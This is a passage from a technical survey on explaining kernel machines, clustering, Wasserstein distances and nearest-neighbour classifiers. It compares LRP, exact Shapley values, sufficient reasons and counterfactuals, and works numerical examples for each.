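Kernel k-means represents each cluster by several examples instead of one centroid, which allows curved boundaries. Each cluster has the outlier score of a small one-class machine. The network has four layers: pair units, a soft maximum over the cluster's own examples, a soft minimum over each competitor's examples, and a minimum over the competitors. With two clusters, this network is the support vector network with equal weights. In that case, the 2021 propagation rules give the same attributions as the classifier method of Bley and colleagues with its reference point at the midpoint.

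The two versions of the paper differ in how exactly they reproduce kernel k-means. The 2019 network exactly reproduces a variant that scales all centroids to the same length. The 2021 network compares average similarities and leaves out how tightly packed each cluster is, which standard kernel k-means takes into account. Suppose an input's average similarity is 0.5 to cluster A and 0.45 to cluster B, and the average similarity within each cluster is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. The squared distances in the kernel's space are $1-2(0.5)+0.9=0.9$ and $1-2(0.45)+0.6=0.7$, so standard kernel k-means assigns the input to B, while the 2021 network assigns it to A. Kauffmann and colleagues note that the two methods agree when the clusters are about equally varied.

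Deep k-means runs k-means on the output of a neural network. The linear units take that output in place of the original features, and standard LRP propagates the relevance through the rest of the network. For methods that don't use centroids, such as hierarchical clustering, Kauffmann and colleagues propose fitting a kernel k-means network to the finished clusters. This fitting requires training, so the result approximates the original clustering.

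### Digits and newsgroups

The 2019 paper tested the method on handwritten digits, with one cluster fixed in advance for each digit. Standard k-means put 63% of the images in the right cluster, while the kernel and deep versions exceeded 90%. Each competing cluster has its own branch of the network, so the relevance can be split by competitor. For one image of a 3, the main competitor was 5, and the top of the digit counted most against 5.

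In a flipping test, the method did better than sensitivity analysis and Gradient × Input but worse than Integrated Gradients and a simple linear approximation. The latter two required a separate search for each image to find a reference point, the nearest point at which the evidence for the cluster vanished. This search made them much slower. The test also replaced flipped pixels with those of the same reference point, which gave both methods an advantage, as Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge.

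In this comparison, unlike the later benchmark for classifiers, all the methods explained the log-odds, so the other methods also benefited from the better-behaved score. The lead over Gradient × Input must therefore come from the propagation rules. The losses show that a method that needs more computation can do better on the same score, at least when the test matches that method's reference point.

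Kauffmann and colleagues also clustered messages from 20 internet newsgroups of the 1990s. The clusters had a purity of only 45%, which is the share of messages that belonged to the most common newsgroup in their cluster. But the words highlighted by the explanations often suggested a sensible reason for grouping messages from different newsgroups. Two such messages shared the word "evidence", along with related words such as "court" and "warrant".

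The 2021 revision instead reports the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement with the newsgroups and 1 for perfect agreement. The clustering scored 0.32. Even a model with its clusters fixed to the true newsgroups scored only 0.45, so the newsgroups are an imperfect standard for this model.

Some of the examples don't support the clusters, though. In 2019, one pair was a message about motorcycles and an advertisement for a car rack that holds bikes, with "bike" among the highlighted words. The word probably means a motorcycle in the first message and a bicycle in the second. In 2021, a message about the planet Mercury shared a cluster with one about atheism that used atoms in an analogy. The explanations show which words put the messages in the same cluster, but a reader still has to judge whether those words are a good reason to group them. A handful of selected messages isn't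 enough to show how often the words are a good reason.

### Distances between datasets

Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, moved from single inputs to whole datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into another. A transport plan specifies how much of each source point $x_k$ goes to each target point $y_l$, and the distance uses the cheapest plan $\pi^*$:

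$$z_{kl}=\|x_k-y_l\|,\qquad W_p=\Big(\sum_{k,l}\pi^*_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

A larger $p$ gives long moves more influence. Finding the plan is an optimisation problem that has no simple form as network layers, so Naumann and colleagues solve it first and then hold the plan fixed. A two-layer network then computes exactly the original distance. The first layer computes the distances between points, and the second combines them. If the best plan is unique, it stays the best after any sufficiently small change to the data, but a large change, such as removing a feature, can make a different plan the best.

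Relevance goes first to pairs of points, in proportion to $\pi^*_{kl}z_{kl}^{\,p}$, and then to features. For $p=2$ and Euclidean distances, the result is short:

$$R_s=\frac{1}{W_2}\sum_{k,l}\pi^*_{kl}\,(x_{ks}-y_{ls})^2$$

These attributions add up to $W_2$. Suppose the source points are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the target points are $(-3,1)$ and $(3,1)$. The optimal plan moves each point outwards by 2 and up by 1, so $W_2=\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The attributions are 1.79 for the first feature and 0.45 for the second. Comparing the averages of the two datasets would attribute the difference only to the second feature, because the average of the first stays at zero while its spread triples.

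Naumann and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with five versions of the distance. Their measure compares the distance left after keeping only the top-ranked features with the distance left after removing them. To two decimal places, the method came first or tied for first in 29 of the 30 cases. The margins were often tiny, and for $p=2$ and Euclidean distances it never beat occlusion by more than 0.05, on scores between about 0.9 and 2.1. The lead was larger when the distance between two points depended only on the feature with the largest difference. Occlusion also has to solve the transport problem again for every feature.

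A second experiment used measurements whose true pairing was known, such as air quality at two times on the same day. Naumann and colleagues hid the pairing and checked whether the attributions matched how much each feature had changed. On the air quality data, the similarity to the true answer was between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. On the electricity data, it was between 0.83 and 0.88. Giving every feature the same relevance scored higher, at 0.84 to 0.94, and a version that paired every source point equally with every target point did better than both. The optimal transport plan does not always match the true pairing, and when it doesn't, an explanation based on it has the same error. Naumann and colleagues likewise describe their method as explaining the distance model rather than the real process.

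They also extended the method to combinations of features, and used it to compare two collections of face photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. The main difference, which accounted for about 26% of the distance, was that Labeled Faces in the Wild contained fewer young women. Smaller differences involved glasses, tennis equipment and photographs showing more than one person.

### Which outputs the networks reproduce

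| Model | Output of the network | What it reproduces | Linear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Minus the logarithm of the kernel sum | The score, after a fixed conversion | No |
| Soft k-means | Log-odds of the cluster | The probability, after a fixed conversion | Yes |
| Ordinary k-means | Smallest difference of squared distances | The chosen cluster | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | The distance itself | The value, with the plan held fixed | No |
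| Two-class support vector machine or nearest-neighbour vote | Rewritten score $g$ | The class | Yes, except for the offset |

The kernel sum of a one-class machine is always $e^{-o}$, so the network ranks inputs by anomaly exactly as the original machine does. An explanation of $o$ therefore also explains why one input is more anomalous than another. In a two-class machine, however, $f$ and $g$ can rank inputs differently.

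An explanation of $g$ is tied to the decision because $g$ is zero at the boundary, whereas the outlier score need not be zero at the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 8 and an input scores 9.67, the attributions divide up nearly all of the 9.67, rather than the 1.67 above the threshold.

The pooling layers also differ in which distances receive the most relevance. In outlier detectors, clusterings and classifiers with soft pooling, most of the relevance goes to the examples or clusters closest to the input. In the Wasserstein network, pairs of points that are farther apart receive more relevance for a given amount moved, because longer moves contribute more to the total.

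## Explaining the same classifiers without rewriting them

Some methods explain kernel machines and nearest-neighbour votes without turning them into networks. For a Gaussian kernel machine, one method computes exact Shapley values of the original score $f$ without the usual enormous number of evaluations. For a nearest-neighbour vote, one can prove which features are enough to fix the class, or find the smallest change to the input that alters it.

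### One kernel factor per feature

The squared distance in a Gaussian kernel is a sum over features, so the kernel itself is a product:

$$e^{-\gamma\|x-u_\ell\|^2}=\prod_s K_{\ell s},\qquad K_{\ell s}=e^{-\gamma(x_s-u_{\ell s})^2}$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the input matches the support vector on that feature. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, remove a feature by setting its factor to 1 in every term of the kernel sum. If only the features in a set $S$ remain, the score is

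$$v(S)=\sum_\ell y_\ell\,\alpha_\ell\prod_{s\in S}K_{\ell s}$$

This needs no average input and no sampling of replacement values. The input simply counts as a perfect match for every support vector on the removed feature. No actual input could match them all if they differ on that feature, so the reference for these Shapley values is not a point in the input space. (Kauffmann and colleagues removed pixels in the same way in their 2018 flipping test.)

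Adding feature $s$ to a set multiplies each support vector's term by $K_{\ell s}$, which changes the term by $(K_{\ell s}-1)$ times its old value. The weight that a Shapley value gives to a set depends only on the set's size. So for each support vector, it is enough to know the sum of the products over all sets of the same size. With $M$ features, this gives

$$\phi_s=\sum_\ell y_\ell\,\alpha_\ell\,(K_{\ell s}-1)\sum_{r=0}^{M-1}\frac{r!\,(M-r-1)!}{M!}\,e_r$$

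where $e_r$ is the sum, over all sets of $r$ other features, of the product of their factors. With three features, and factors $a$ and $b$ for the other two, $e_0=1$, $e_1=a+b$ and $e_2=ab$, and their weights are $\frac13$, $\frac16$ and $\frac13$.

The numbers $e_r$ are the coefficients of the polynomial $\prod(1+K_{\ell i}\,t)$, taken over the other features $i$. Multiplying the factors one at a time gives these coefficients without listing any sets. The PKeX-Shapley algorithm builds up such products from the first feature forwards and from the last feature backwards, then combines the two at each feature. Computing all $M$ values for $n$ support vectors takes time proportional to $M^2n$. One evaluation of the machine takes time proportional to $Mn$, so an explanation takes roughly as long as $M$ evaluations, compared with about two for LRP.

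The values add up to $f(x)-\theta-\sum_\ell y_\ell\alpha_\ell$. Training a support vector machine with an offset requires the sum over $\ell$ to be zero, so the values then add up to $f(x)-\theta$.

### The three-point machine again

The signed weights of the three-point machine also add up to zero, and it has no offset, so its Shapley values add up to $f$. At $x=(1.5,0.5)$, the similarities to the three support vectors depend on which features remain:

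| Features kept | Similarity to (2, 0) | Similarity to (0, 2) | Similarity to (0, 0), weight −2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.779 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.673 |
| Second | 0.779 | 0.105 | 0.779 | −0.673 |
| Both | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.082 | 0.453 |

The first feature raises the score by 0.673 if added first and by 1.127 if added second, which averages to 0.900. The second feature changes the score by −0.673 or −0.220, an average of −0.447. The two averages add up to $f=0.453$.

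With the midpoint as reference, LRP on the rewritten score $g$ gave the second feature only −0.04 out of a total of 1.93. On that feature, the input is 0.5 away from both $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$, the two support vectors that matter most here. This distance multiplies both similarities by 0.779. The factor cancels in $g$, which depends on a ratio, but it lowers $f$ when $f$ is positive, because $f$ is a difference.

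The earlier machine with $\gamma=10$, a positive support vector at $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(-1,1)$ isolates this effect. At $(1,1.3)$, the exact Shapley values of $f$ are 0.70 and −0.30, so the second feature counts against the decision even though both support vectors have the same value on it. LRP on $g$ gives 4 and 0. Both explanations are correct for the score they explain. Being 0.3 away from the data on the second feature lowers $f$ but has no effect on which side of the boundary the input is on.

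Mohammadi and colleagues found the same shrinkage when they extended their method to the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses kernels to measure how much two datasets differ. In a test with 20 variables, the ten that had the same distribution in both datasets consistently received negative values rather than values near zero. An extra factor below 1 shrinks all the similarities, which makes the datasets look more alike.

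The choice of score explains only part of the gap in the three-point machine. Calculating $g$ for all four rows of the table gives Shapley values of 1.66 and −0.34 for $g$, so the second feature still counts more than it does under LRP. LRP fixes the support vectors' shares at their values for the full input, where $(0,2)$ has 2% of the positive kernel sum. That share is 12% when only the second feature remains and 50% when no features remain. Shapley values average over all these cases, so the more distant support vector has more influence.

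For larger problems, the factor trick can't be used to compute Shapley values of the rewritten score $g$. It works on $f$ because $f$ is a sum over support vectors, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values. But $g$ takes the logarithm of each class's kernel sum, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per support vector. Computing Shapley values of $g$ would require evaluating both kernel sums for every set of features, or sampling the sets.

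The exception is when each class has only one support vector. The logarithm then acts on a single product and turns it into a sum over features. Removing a feature deletes its term, so the Shapley values of $g$ are exactly $(x_s-u_{js})^2-(x_s-u_{is})^2$. LRP gives the same values when the reference point is the midpoint between the two support vectors.

### How much exact computation gains

To measure sampling error, Mohammadi and colleagues trained support vector regression models on synthetic data with 10 to 50 features. They computed exact values for 100 inputs per model, then estimated the same values from a sample of feature sets. Both calculations removed features in the same way, so any disagreement came from the sampling. With 10 features, the error was about 0.005 for 200 sampled sets. With 50 features, it was above 9 for 200 sets, above 1 for 10,000, and close to 0.05 only for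 100,000.

The error measure adds up the relative errors of all 50 features, so an error of 9 is an average of only 18% per feature, and an error of 1 is an average of 2%. Ten thousand samples would probably be enough to find the most important features, but not to rank features of similar importance.

A second experiment used three regression problems in which only 17 of 50 features mattered. The exact method ranked those 17 at the top at least as well as four sampling-based methods did, and three of the four did worse as the target function became more complex. The exact method took just over two seconds per input, while the sampling methods took around 30 seconds with 500 sets. The sampling methods also removed features differently, using 100 background examples, so the comparison can't show whether the exact method's results come from exact computation or from how it removes features.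 One of the three targets, $\exp(-\sum x_i^2)$, is a product with one factor per feature, which may suit the exact method's way of removing features.

The method works only with kernels that are products over features. These include the Laplacian kernel based on Manhattan distance, but generally not a Gaussian kernel with a Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations between features. The neural network rewriting handles that Gaussian kernel without difficulty.

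Nobody has tested exact Shapley values on the flipping benchmark for distance-based classifiers. Bley and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that used ten random orders, so their results do not show how the exact values would rank.

### Earlier exact methods for molecules

Chemists often describe a molecule by a list of zeros and ones that record which structural fragments it contains. Feldmann and Bajorath (2022), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel*, found a way to compute exact Shapley values for support vector machines that use the Tanimoto kernel. This kernel divides the number of fragments two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has. The exact values correlated only to a limited extent with those from SHAP.

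Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, computed exact Shapley values for the Gaussian kernel. For binary features, the squared distance is a Hamming distance, so all sets with the same numbers of shared and differing fragments have the same kernel value, and one can count these sets instead of listing them. The computing time grows at most with the square of the number of features. *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution* later covered four kernels.

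These methods do not all agree on the score that remains when every feature is gone. Mastropietro and colleagues set the kernel to 0 for the empty set, whereas PKeX-Shapley sets it to 1. In their worked example, two molecules share two fragments and differ on two others. With $\gamma=\frac12$, the kernel value is $e^{-1}\approx0.368$:

| Kernel value with no features | Each shared fragment | Each differing fragment | Sum plus starting value |
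|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.066 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.316 | 0.368 |

Both rows are exact, meaning that they have no sampling error for a given definition of removal. If similarity starts at 0, a shared fragment gets credit for making the molecules similar. If it starts at 1, the molecules count as identical until a difference appears, so a shared fragment gets no credit. The definition of removal can matter more than sampling error.

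This complicates the main experimental result of Mastropietro and colleagues. They trained a support vector machine on 5,487 features to distinguish 287 molecules that bind to a particular receptor from 287 random ones. It was 93% accurate. The median correlation between their exact values and those from KernelSHAP, the general sampling version of SHAP, was only 0.12. The KernelSHAP values for the support vector machine correlated much more strongly, at 0.75, with those for a random forest trained on the same data.

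They conclude that SHAP approximates the exact values badly. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two methods remove features, since KernelSHAP replaced removed features with values from 100 training molecules, while the exact method dropped them from the distance calculation. Running KernelSHAP with the exact method's removal rule, as Mohammadi and colleagues did in their sampling test, would have shown how much of the disagreement was sampling error.

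### Guaranteed explanations for nearest neighbours

An attribution does not guarantee that its top-ranked features are enough to produce the decision. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Barceló and colleagues study two kinds of explanation that do come with guarantees.

A sufficient reason is a set of an input's features whose values guarantee its class, whatever the values of the other features. It is minimal if no feature can be left out. One of their examples has three features with values 0 or 1 and uses $k=1$. The positive examples are $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and the other five combinations are negative. For the input $(0,0,0)$, the third feature alone is a sufficient reason, because every combination with a 0 there is negative. The first two features together are also a sufficient reason, but neither of them is enough alone. Both reasons are minimal, but the third feature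 alone is the smallest sufficient reason.

A counterfactual is an input that gets a different class from the original, and the nearest one shows the smallest change that would alter the decision. In the earlier vote among six examples, the input $(1,1)$ is positive, and the plane of the deciding pair is the closest part of the boundary. The shortest path to that plane is parallel to the pair's weight vector $(6,2)$ and reaches the boundary at $(0.7,0.9)$, a distance of 0.32, and any further step in the same direction changes the class.

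The only sufficient reason in this vote contains both features, because the class becomes negative if the first stays at 1 and the second drops to −2, or if the second stays at 1 and the first drops to 0.6. With continuous features, a sufficient reason has to guarantee the class for every possible value of the other features, however unrealistic, so it can easily include too many features to be informative.

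### Why the distance matters

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to compute these explanations. A problem is polynomial if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows such an algorithm, and NP-complete if it also belongs to that class. The results hold for each fixed odd $k$:

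| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason | Finding a smallest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Manhattan | NP-complete | Polynomial for $k=1$, hard for $k\ge3$ | NP-hard |
| Hamming, on features of 0 or 1 | NP-complete | Polynomial for $k=1$, hard for $k\ge3$ | NP-hard |

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard because it can encode the vertex cover problem, which is to choose as few points of a graph as possible so that every link has a chosen endpoint. Each point becomes a feature, and each link becomes a negative example with 1s only at its two endpoints. Each negative example comes with two positive ones, made by changing one or the other of its 1s to 0. The input to be explained is all zeros. If a set of features includes neither endpoint of a link, both endpoints can change to 1, which turns the input into that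 link's negative example. A sufficient reason must therefore include at least one endpoint of every link.

A minimal reason is easier to find when we can check in polynomial time whether a set of features guarantees the classifier's decision. We start with all the features and try removing them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would break the guarantee.

The polynomial-time results for Euclidean distance use the same comparisons as the rewritten network. The input is at least as close to $u_i$ as to $u_j$ exactly when $z_{ij}\ge0$, which is a linear condition. Each class's region is made up of polyhedra described by lists of such conditions. To check a sufficient reason, one fixes the chosen features and uses linear programming to test whether changing the others can move the input into any polyhedron of the other class. To find the nearest counterfactual, one minimises the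 squared distance from the input to each of these polyhedra, which is a convex quadratic problem. Efficient algorithms exist for both kinds of problem.

The polynomial bound still grows steeply with $k$. With 500 examples per class, each class has 500 polyhedra for $k=1$, about 62 million for $k=3$ and more than two trillion for $k=5$. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under widely believed assumptions, any algorithm for finding nearest counterfactuals has a running time whose exponent grows with $k$.

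With Manhattan distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete even for $k=1$ and one example per class. This is because of the flat stretches that prevented linear detection units. A feature may have to move a long way across such a stretch before the move helps change the classification. Choosing which features to move then becomes a knapsack problem, which weighs the distance each feature must move against how much that move helps.

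With Manhattan distance and $k=1$, it is simple to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. For each example of the opposite class, one copies its values into the features outside the set and sees whether the class changes. If it never does, no other values can change it, so the set is a sufficient reason.

The experiments all used $k=1$, on images of handwritten digits and on random data. Barceló and colleagues report that even the NP-hard explanations took under two minutes to compute on a 2020 laptop, for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. They are more cautious when discussing the results, where they mention up to a thousand examples. For features that are 0 or 1, they compared a commercial optimisation program with a logic solver. The logic solver's encoding needs one constraint for every pair of opposite-class examples, which is also the number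 of detection units in the network. The optimisation program scaled much better, although it ran on eight processor threads and the logic solver on one.

Two minutes is acceptable for a disputed decision but too slow for explaining thousands of inputs. For a Euclidean classifier with $k=1$, it would be faster to rank the features with LRP and then check whether the top few form a sufficient reason. The check takes one linear program for each example of the opposite class.

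### A smooth stand-in

An older approach approximates the classifier with a smooth model and explains that model instead. Baehrens and colleagues label the training examples with the classifier's own predictions and centre a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ on each one. If $P(x)$ is the sum of the Gaussians for examples predicted positive and $N(x)$ is the sum for those predicted negative, the smooth model's probability for the positive class is $P/(P+N)$. They choose the $\sigma$ that makes the model's predictions differ least from the classifier's, and use the slope of the probability as the explanation.

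They tried this on 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, using a nearest-neighbour classifier that separated versicolor from two other species. The best stand-in had $\sigma=0.26$ and an error of 3%. Its slopes gave a different explanation for each of the other two species: setosa has smaller petals than versicolor, and virginica has larger ones.

The stand-in is closely related to the rewritten support vector machine. With $\gamma=1/(2\sigma^2)$, its log-odds are $\gamma g$ for a machine with equal weights and no offset, and the slope of its probability $p$ is

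$$\nabla p=\gamma\,p\,(1-p)\,\nabla g$$

The factor in front of $\nabla g$ is the same for every feature, so for any one input the stand-in's slopes have the same signs and ranking as the slopes of a network with soft pooling (with $\gamma\approx7.4$ for the irises). But that network only approximates the nearest-neighbour vote, so where the two disagree, the slopes explain a decision that the classifier did not make.

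The approach works for any classifier, including a nearest-neighbour vote with Manhattan distance, because it needs only the classifier's predictions. It can also use the classifier to label as many extra examples as required. Baehrens and colleagues warn that the fit needs care when there are many features.

### What each approach provides

| Approach | What it explains | What it guarantees | Cost per input |
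|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on the rewritten score | Which features put the input on its side of the boundary | The score has the right sign, but the attributions need not add up to it | About two evaluations |
| Exact Shapley values | How features raised or lowered the original score of a kernel machine | The values add up to the change in score, for the chosen definition of removal | About one evaluation per feature |
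| Sufficient reason | Which features fix a nearest-neighbour decision | The class stays the same for all values of the other features | Many linear programs for Euclidean distance; finding a smallest one is NP-hard |
| Nearest counterfactual | The smallest change that alters a nearest-neighbour decision | No closer input has a different class | Many quadratic programs for Euclidean distance; NP-complete for Manhattan |
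| Smooth stand-in | Which small changes most affect the imitation | Nothing about the original classifier | About one evaluation, after fitting the stand-in |

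## Whether the explanation depends on the choice of rewriting

LRP works backwards through a network's layers, so it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same output through different layers. Rewriting a classifier also involves choosing the output score, which only has to agree with the original score in sign.

### Different layers for the same output

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, and that this task does not involve how the network computes the output. Methods based on slopes meet the requirement because the chain rule gives the same slope whatever the intermediate steps are. LRP passes back finite shares instead of slopes,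 and the chain rule does not hold for finite shares.

Their counterexample is a pair of small networks:

$$\max\{0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max\{0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\}$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at $(3,1)$ both give 1. If LRP distributes relevance in proportion to each input's contribution and gives none to the constants, the attributions are $(1.5,-0.5)$ for the first network and $(2,-1)$ for the second.

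Newer LRP rules have the same weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, the rule gives $(6,6,12)$ if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and $(12,6,6)$ if it multiplies the last two first. The effect can be much larger. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an extra layer that leaves an image classifier's output unchanged but, under one LRP rule, moves nearly all the relevance to image regions with no connection to that output.

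The rewritten score $g$ also has several possible layouts. In the three-point machine at $(1.5,0.5)$, a network with one linear unit per support vector and a reference point of zero gives the attributions $(5.89,0.04)$. A network with one squared distance per support vector, shared out by squared differences, gives $(1.96,-0.04)$. These are the two ends of the range $\mathcal E_\eta$, which Bley and colleagues obtain from pairs. For a given $\eta$, the layout does not matter, because the formula for $\mathcal E_\eta$ uses only the support vectors, their weights and $\gamma$.

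Two machines with the same $f$ can still get different attributions in one case. Suppose the training data contain the point $(1.5,1.5)$ twice, once with each label, and both copies become support vectors with weight 2. They cancel in $f$, which is the difference between the kernel sums $P$ and $N$, but not in $g$, which depends on the ratio of $P$ to $N$. Adding them changes Gradient × Input on $g$ at $(1.5,0.5)$ from $(5.89,0.04)$ to $(1.46,-0.39)$.

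Training makes this worse because raising both weights by the same amount leaves the kernel terms of the training objective unchanged and increases the sum of the weights. At the optimum, at least one of the two copies therefore always has its weight at the cap $C$. Merging identical points before rewriting, and keeping only the difference between their weights, solves the problem. Gaussian functions with different centres are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero. After merging, $f$ therefore determines the support vectors and their weights, which in turn determine $g$ and $\mathcal E_\eta$.

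### Different scores for the same decisions

Implementation invariance does not settle the choice between $f$ and $g$, because they are different functions. Gradient × Input is implementation invariant, yet at $(1.5,0.5)$ it gives $(1.60,-0.20)$ on $f$ and $(5.89,0.04)$ on $g$. The second feature therefore counts slightly against the decision under $f$ and very slightly for it under $g$.

The motive behind the requirement does apply here. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without it, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. The scores $f$ and $g$ have the same decision surface, and so do infinitely many others, since multiplying $g$ by any positive function changes no decision. For example, take

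$$h(x)=g(x)\,e^{2.96\,(x_2-x_1+1)}$$

The exponential factor equals 1 at $(1.5,0.5)$, so $h$ and $g$ have the same value there, 1.325. But the slopes of $h$ are $(0,4)$, so Gradient × Input gives $(0,2)$. This attributes the whole decision to the second feature, which hardly mattered before.

The same trick works for any input $x_0$ not on the decision boundary. Multiplying $g$ by $e^{a\cdot(x-x_0)}$ changes the slopes at $x_0$ to $\nabla g(x_0)+g(x_0)\,a$, and one can choose $a$ to produce any list of slopes. Agreement in sign is therefore not enough to justify an explanation of $g$.

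Nobody would choose $h$ in practice, but some choice is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that studies should report them. They show that Integrated Gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance, divides the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ equally between the features with the reference point $(0,0)$, but assigns all of it to the second feature with $(1,0)$.

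### Agreement at the boundary

The best reply to the objection is that the scores agree where the decision changes. If $h=c\,g$ for a smooth positive function $c$, then

$$\nabla h=c\,\nabla g+g\,\nabla c$$

On the boundary $g$ is zero, so the last term vanishes and the slopes of $h$ are a positive multiple of the slopes of $g$. This holds for any two smooth scores with the same decisions, provided that neither has a slope of zero there. (The cube of $g$ has the same sign as $g$, but it is flat along the whole boundary.)

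The point $(1.156,0.5)$ is on the boundary of the three-point machine. The slopes there are $(1.53,0.11)$ for $f$ and $(3.73,0.27)$ for $g$, and Gradient × Input attributes 97% of the total to the first feature with either score. At $(1.5,0.5)$, the slope of $f$ in the second feature is −0.41, while the slope of $g$ is still positive.

This agreement can also be used to explain inputs away from the boundary, by finding the nearest boundary point. For $(1.5,0.5)$ this is about $(1.157,0.477)$, so the shortest way to change the decision is to lower the first feature by 0.343 and the second by 0.023. This explanation depends only on the decisions, but it is the nearest counterfactual, so it shows what would change the class and doesn't divide a score among the features.

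Away from the boundary, $g$ needs a different justification, and one is that it is a log-ratio. If we want a score that depends only on the ratio $P/N$, any smooth function that rises steadily with this ratio has a gradient parallel to that of $g$ at *every* input, so choosing among these functions affects only the scale of Gradient × Input. Such a score ignores how close the input is to the data as a whole. This seems reasonable when explaining why an input belongs to one class and not the other, but the classifier does not require it.

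A nearest-neighbour vote has no kernel sums, and its rewriting is more arbitrary. The network uses squared distances because they give linear units. The vote would be the same with plain distances or with their ratio. In the vote among six examples at $(1,1)$, the deciding examples are at squared distances 2 and 4:

| Rewritten score | Value | Slopes | First feature's share of Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
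| Difference of squared distances | 2 | (6, 2) | 75% |
| Difference of distances | 0.59 | (1.71, 0.71) | 71% |
| Logarithm of the ratio of squared distances | 0.69 | (2, 1) | 67% |

All three have the same signs and ranking here, so the choice between them doesn't affect which feature appears to matter more. But a claim that the first feature accounts for 75% of the evidence would depend on the squaring.

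The score $g$ removes the kernel's bumps, which is a good reason to prefer it to $f$, but the same reason applies to any other score without those bumps. The flipping test is more useful for choosing a score because it applies in the same way to all scores that give the same decisions. In that test, Gradient × Input always did better on $g$ than on $f$. Nobody has compared $g$ with other scores that have the same sign.

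### The critique of deep Taylor decomposition

The LRP rules for these networks come from deep Taylor decomposition, which needs a reference point, called a root point, for each unit. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this theory provides much less support than its users have assumed.

A network whose units set negative values to zero is linear within each of many small regions, so a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point is in the same region as the input. Applying the expansion layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to multiplying the network's slopes by the difference between the input and the root point. With a root point of zero, this is Gradient × Input.

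If the root points depend on the input, their derivatives with respect to it also affect the attribution. The theory hardly restricts this dependence, so one can choose it to produce any attribution. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory "under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient". They also considered smooth units, for which each further layer adds higher-order derivatives whose effects are hard to predict.

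One experiment used a network with three layers of ten units and random weights, and checked the root points that four common rules imply for 1,000 inputs. If a root point is in the right region, the network has the same slopes there as at the input. None of the rules always gave root points that met this condition, and under one rule only 39% did. Under that rule, 14% of the root points gave exactly the same output as the input, so they could not explain that output.

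A second experiment used a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Earlier work had found that an LRP rule passing back only positive contributions highlighted the right objects. Sixt and Landgraf computed 1,000 of these explanations for the correct answer and then for a wrong one. The highlighted regions hardly changed between the two answers, but they did change with the question. The rule had located the objects the question was about without showing the evidence for a particular answer.

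This last failure does not occur with $\mathcal E_\eta$, which keeps negative contributions. Swapping the two classes only reverses the sign of every attribution.

The result for fixed root points does apply. One end of the range, $\mathcal E_0$, is Gradient × Input on $g$, and in the three-point machine the other end has a similar form:

$$\mathcal E_1(x)=\nabla g(x)\odot\big(x-(1,1)\big)$$

In larger machines, each pair has its own fixed midpoint, and the mixture of midpoints changes as the pair weights $p_ip_j$ change with $x$. The explanation therefore depends on the reference points chosen in the propagation step as well as on the slopes of $g$.

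The objection that anything can be justified applies more to the theory than to the finished formula. For a given $g$, with the weights set by $\beta=\gamma$, changing $\eta$ can only move the attributions along a straight line between $\mathcal E_0$ and $\mathcal E_1$. In the three-point machine, the first feature's attribution at $(1.5,0.5)$ stays between 1.96 and 5.89, while the second feature's changes sign at $\eta=0.5$. But deep Taylor decomposition also allows other root points, including the nearest point at which each unit is zero, which moves with the input. It gives no reason to prefer the midpoints, so they have to be justified by the flipping tests and by the plain meaning of $\mathcal E_1$ as a comparison of squared differences.

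Sixt and Landgraf also question treating a changing factor as constant, as Bley and colleagues do with the pair weights. For a support vector machine without an offset, this omits only the slope of $(H_--H_+)/\gamma$, the entropy term by which the sum of the pairs' relevances differs from $g$. In the three-point machine, including it would change the slopes from $(3.93,0.07)$ to $(4.21,-0.21)$. Omitting it is better here because that leaves exactly the slope of $g$.

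Some indirect evidence for this practice comes from language models, where similar weights determine how much attention each word receives. You and colleagues found that holding these weights constant made LRP agree better with occlusion, especially in the middle and later layers. However, the version that also passed relevance through the weights did better on insertion and deletion tests.

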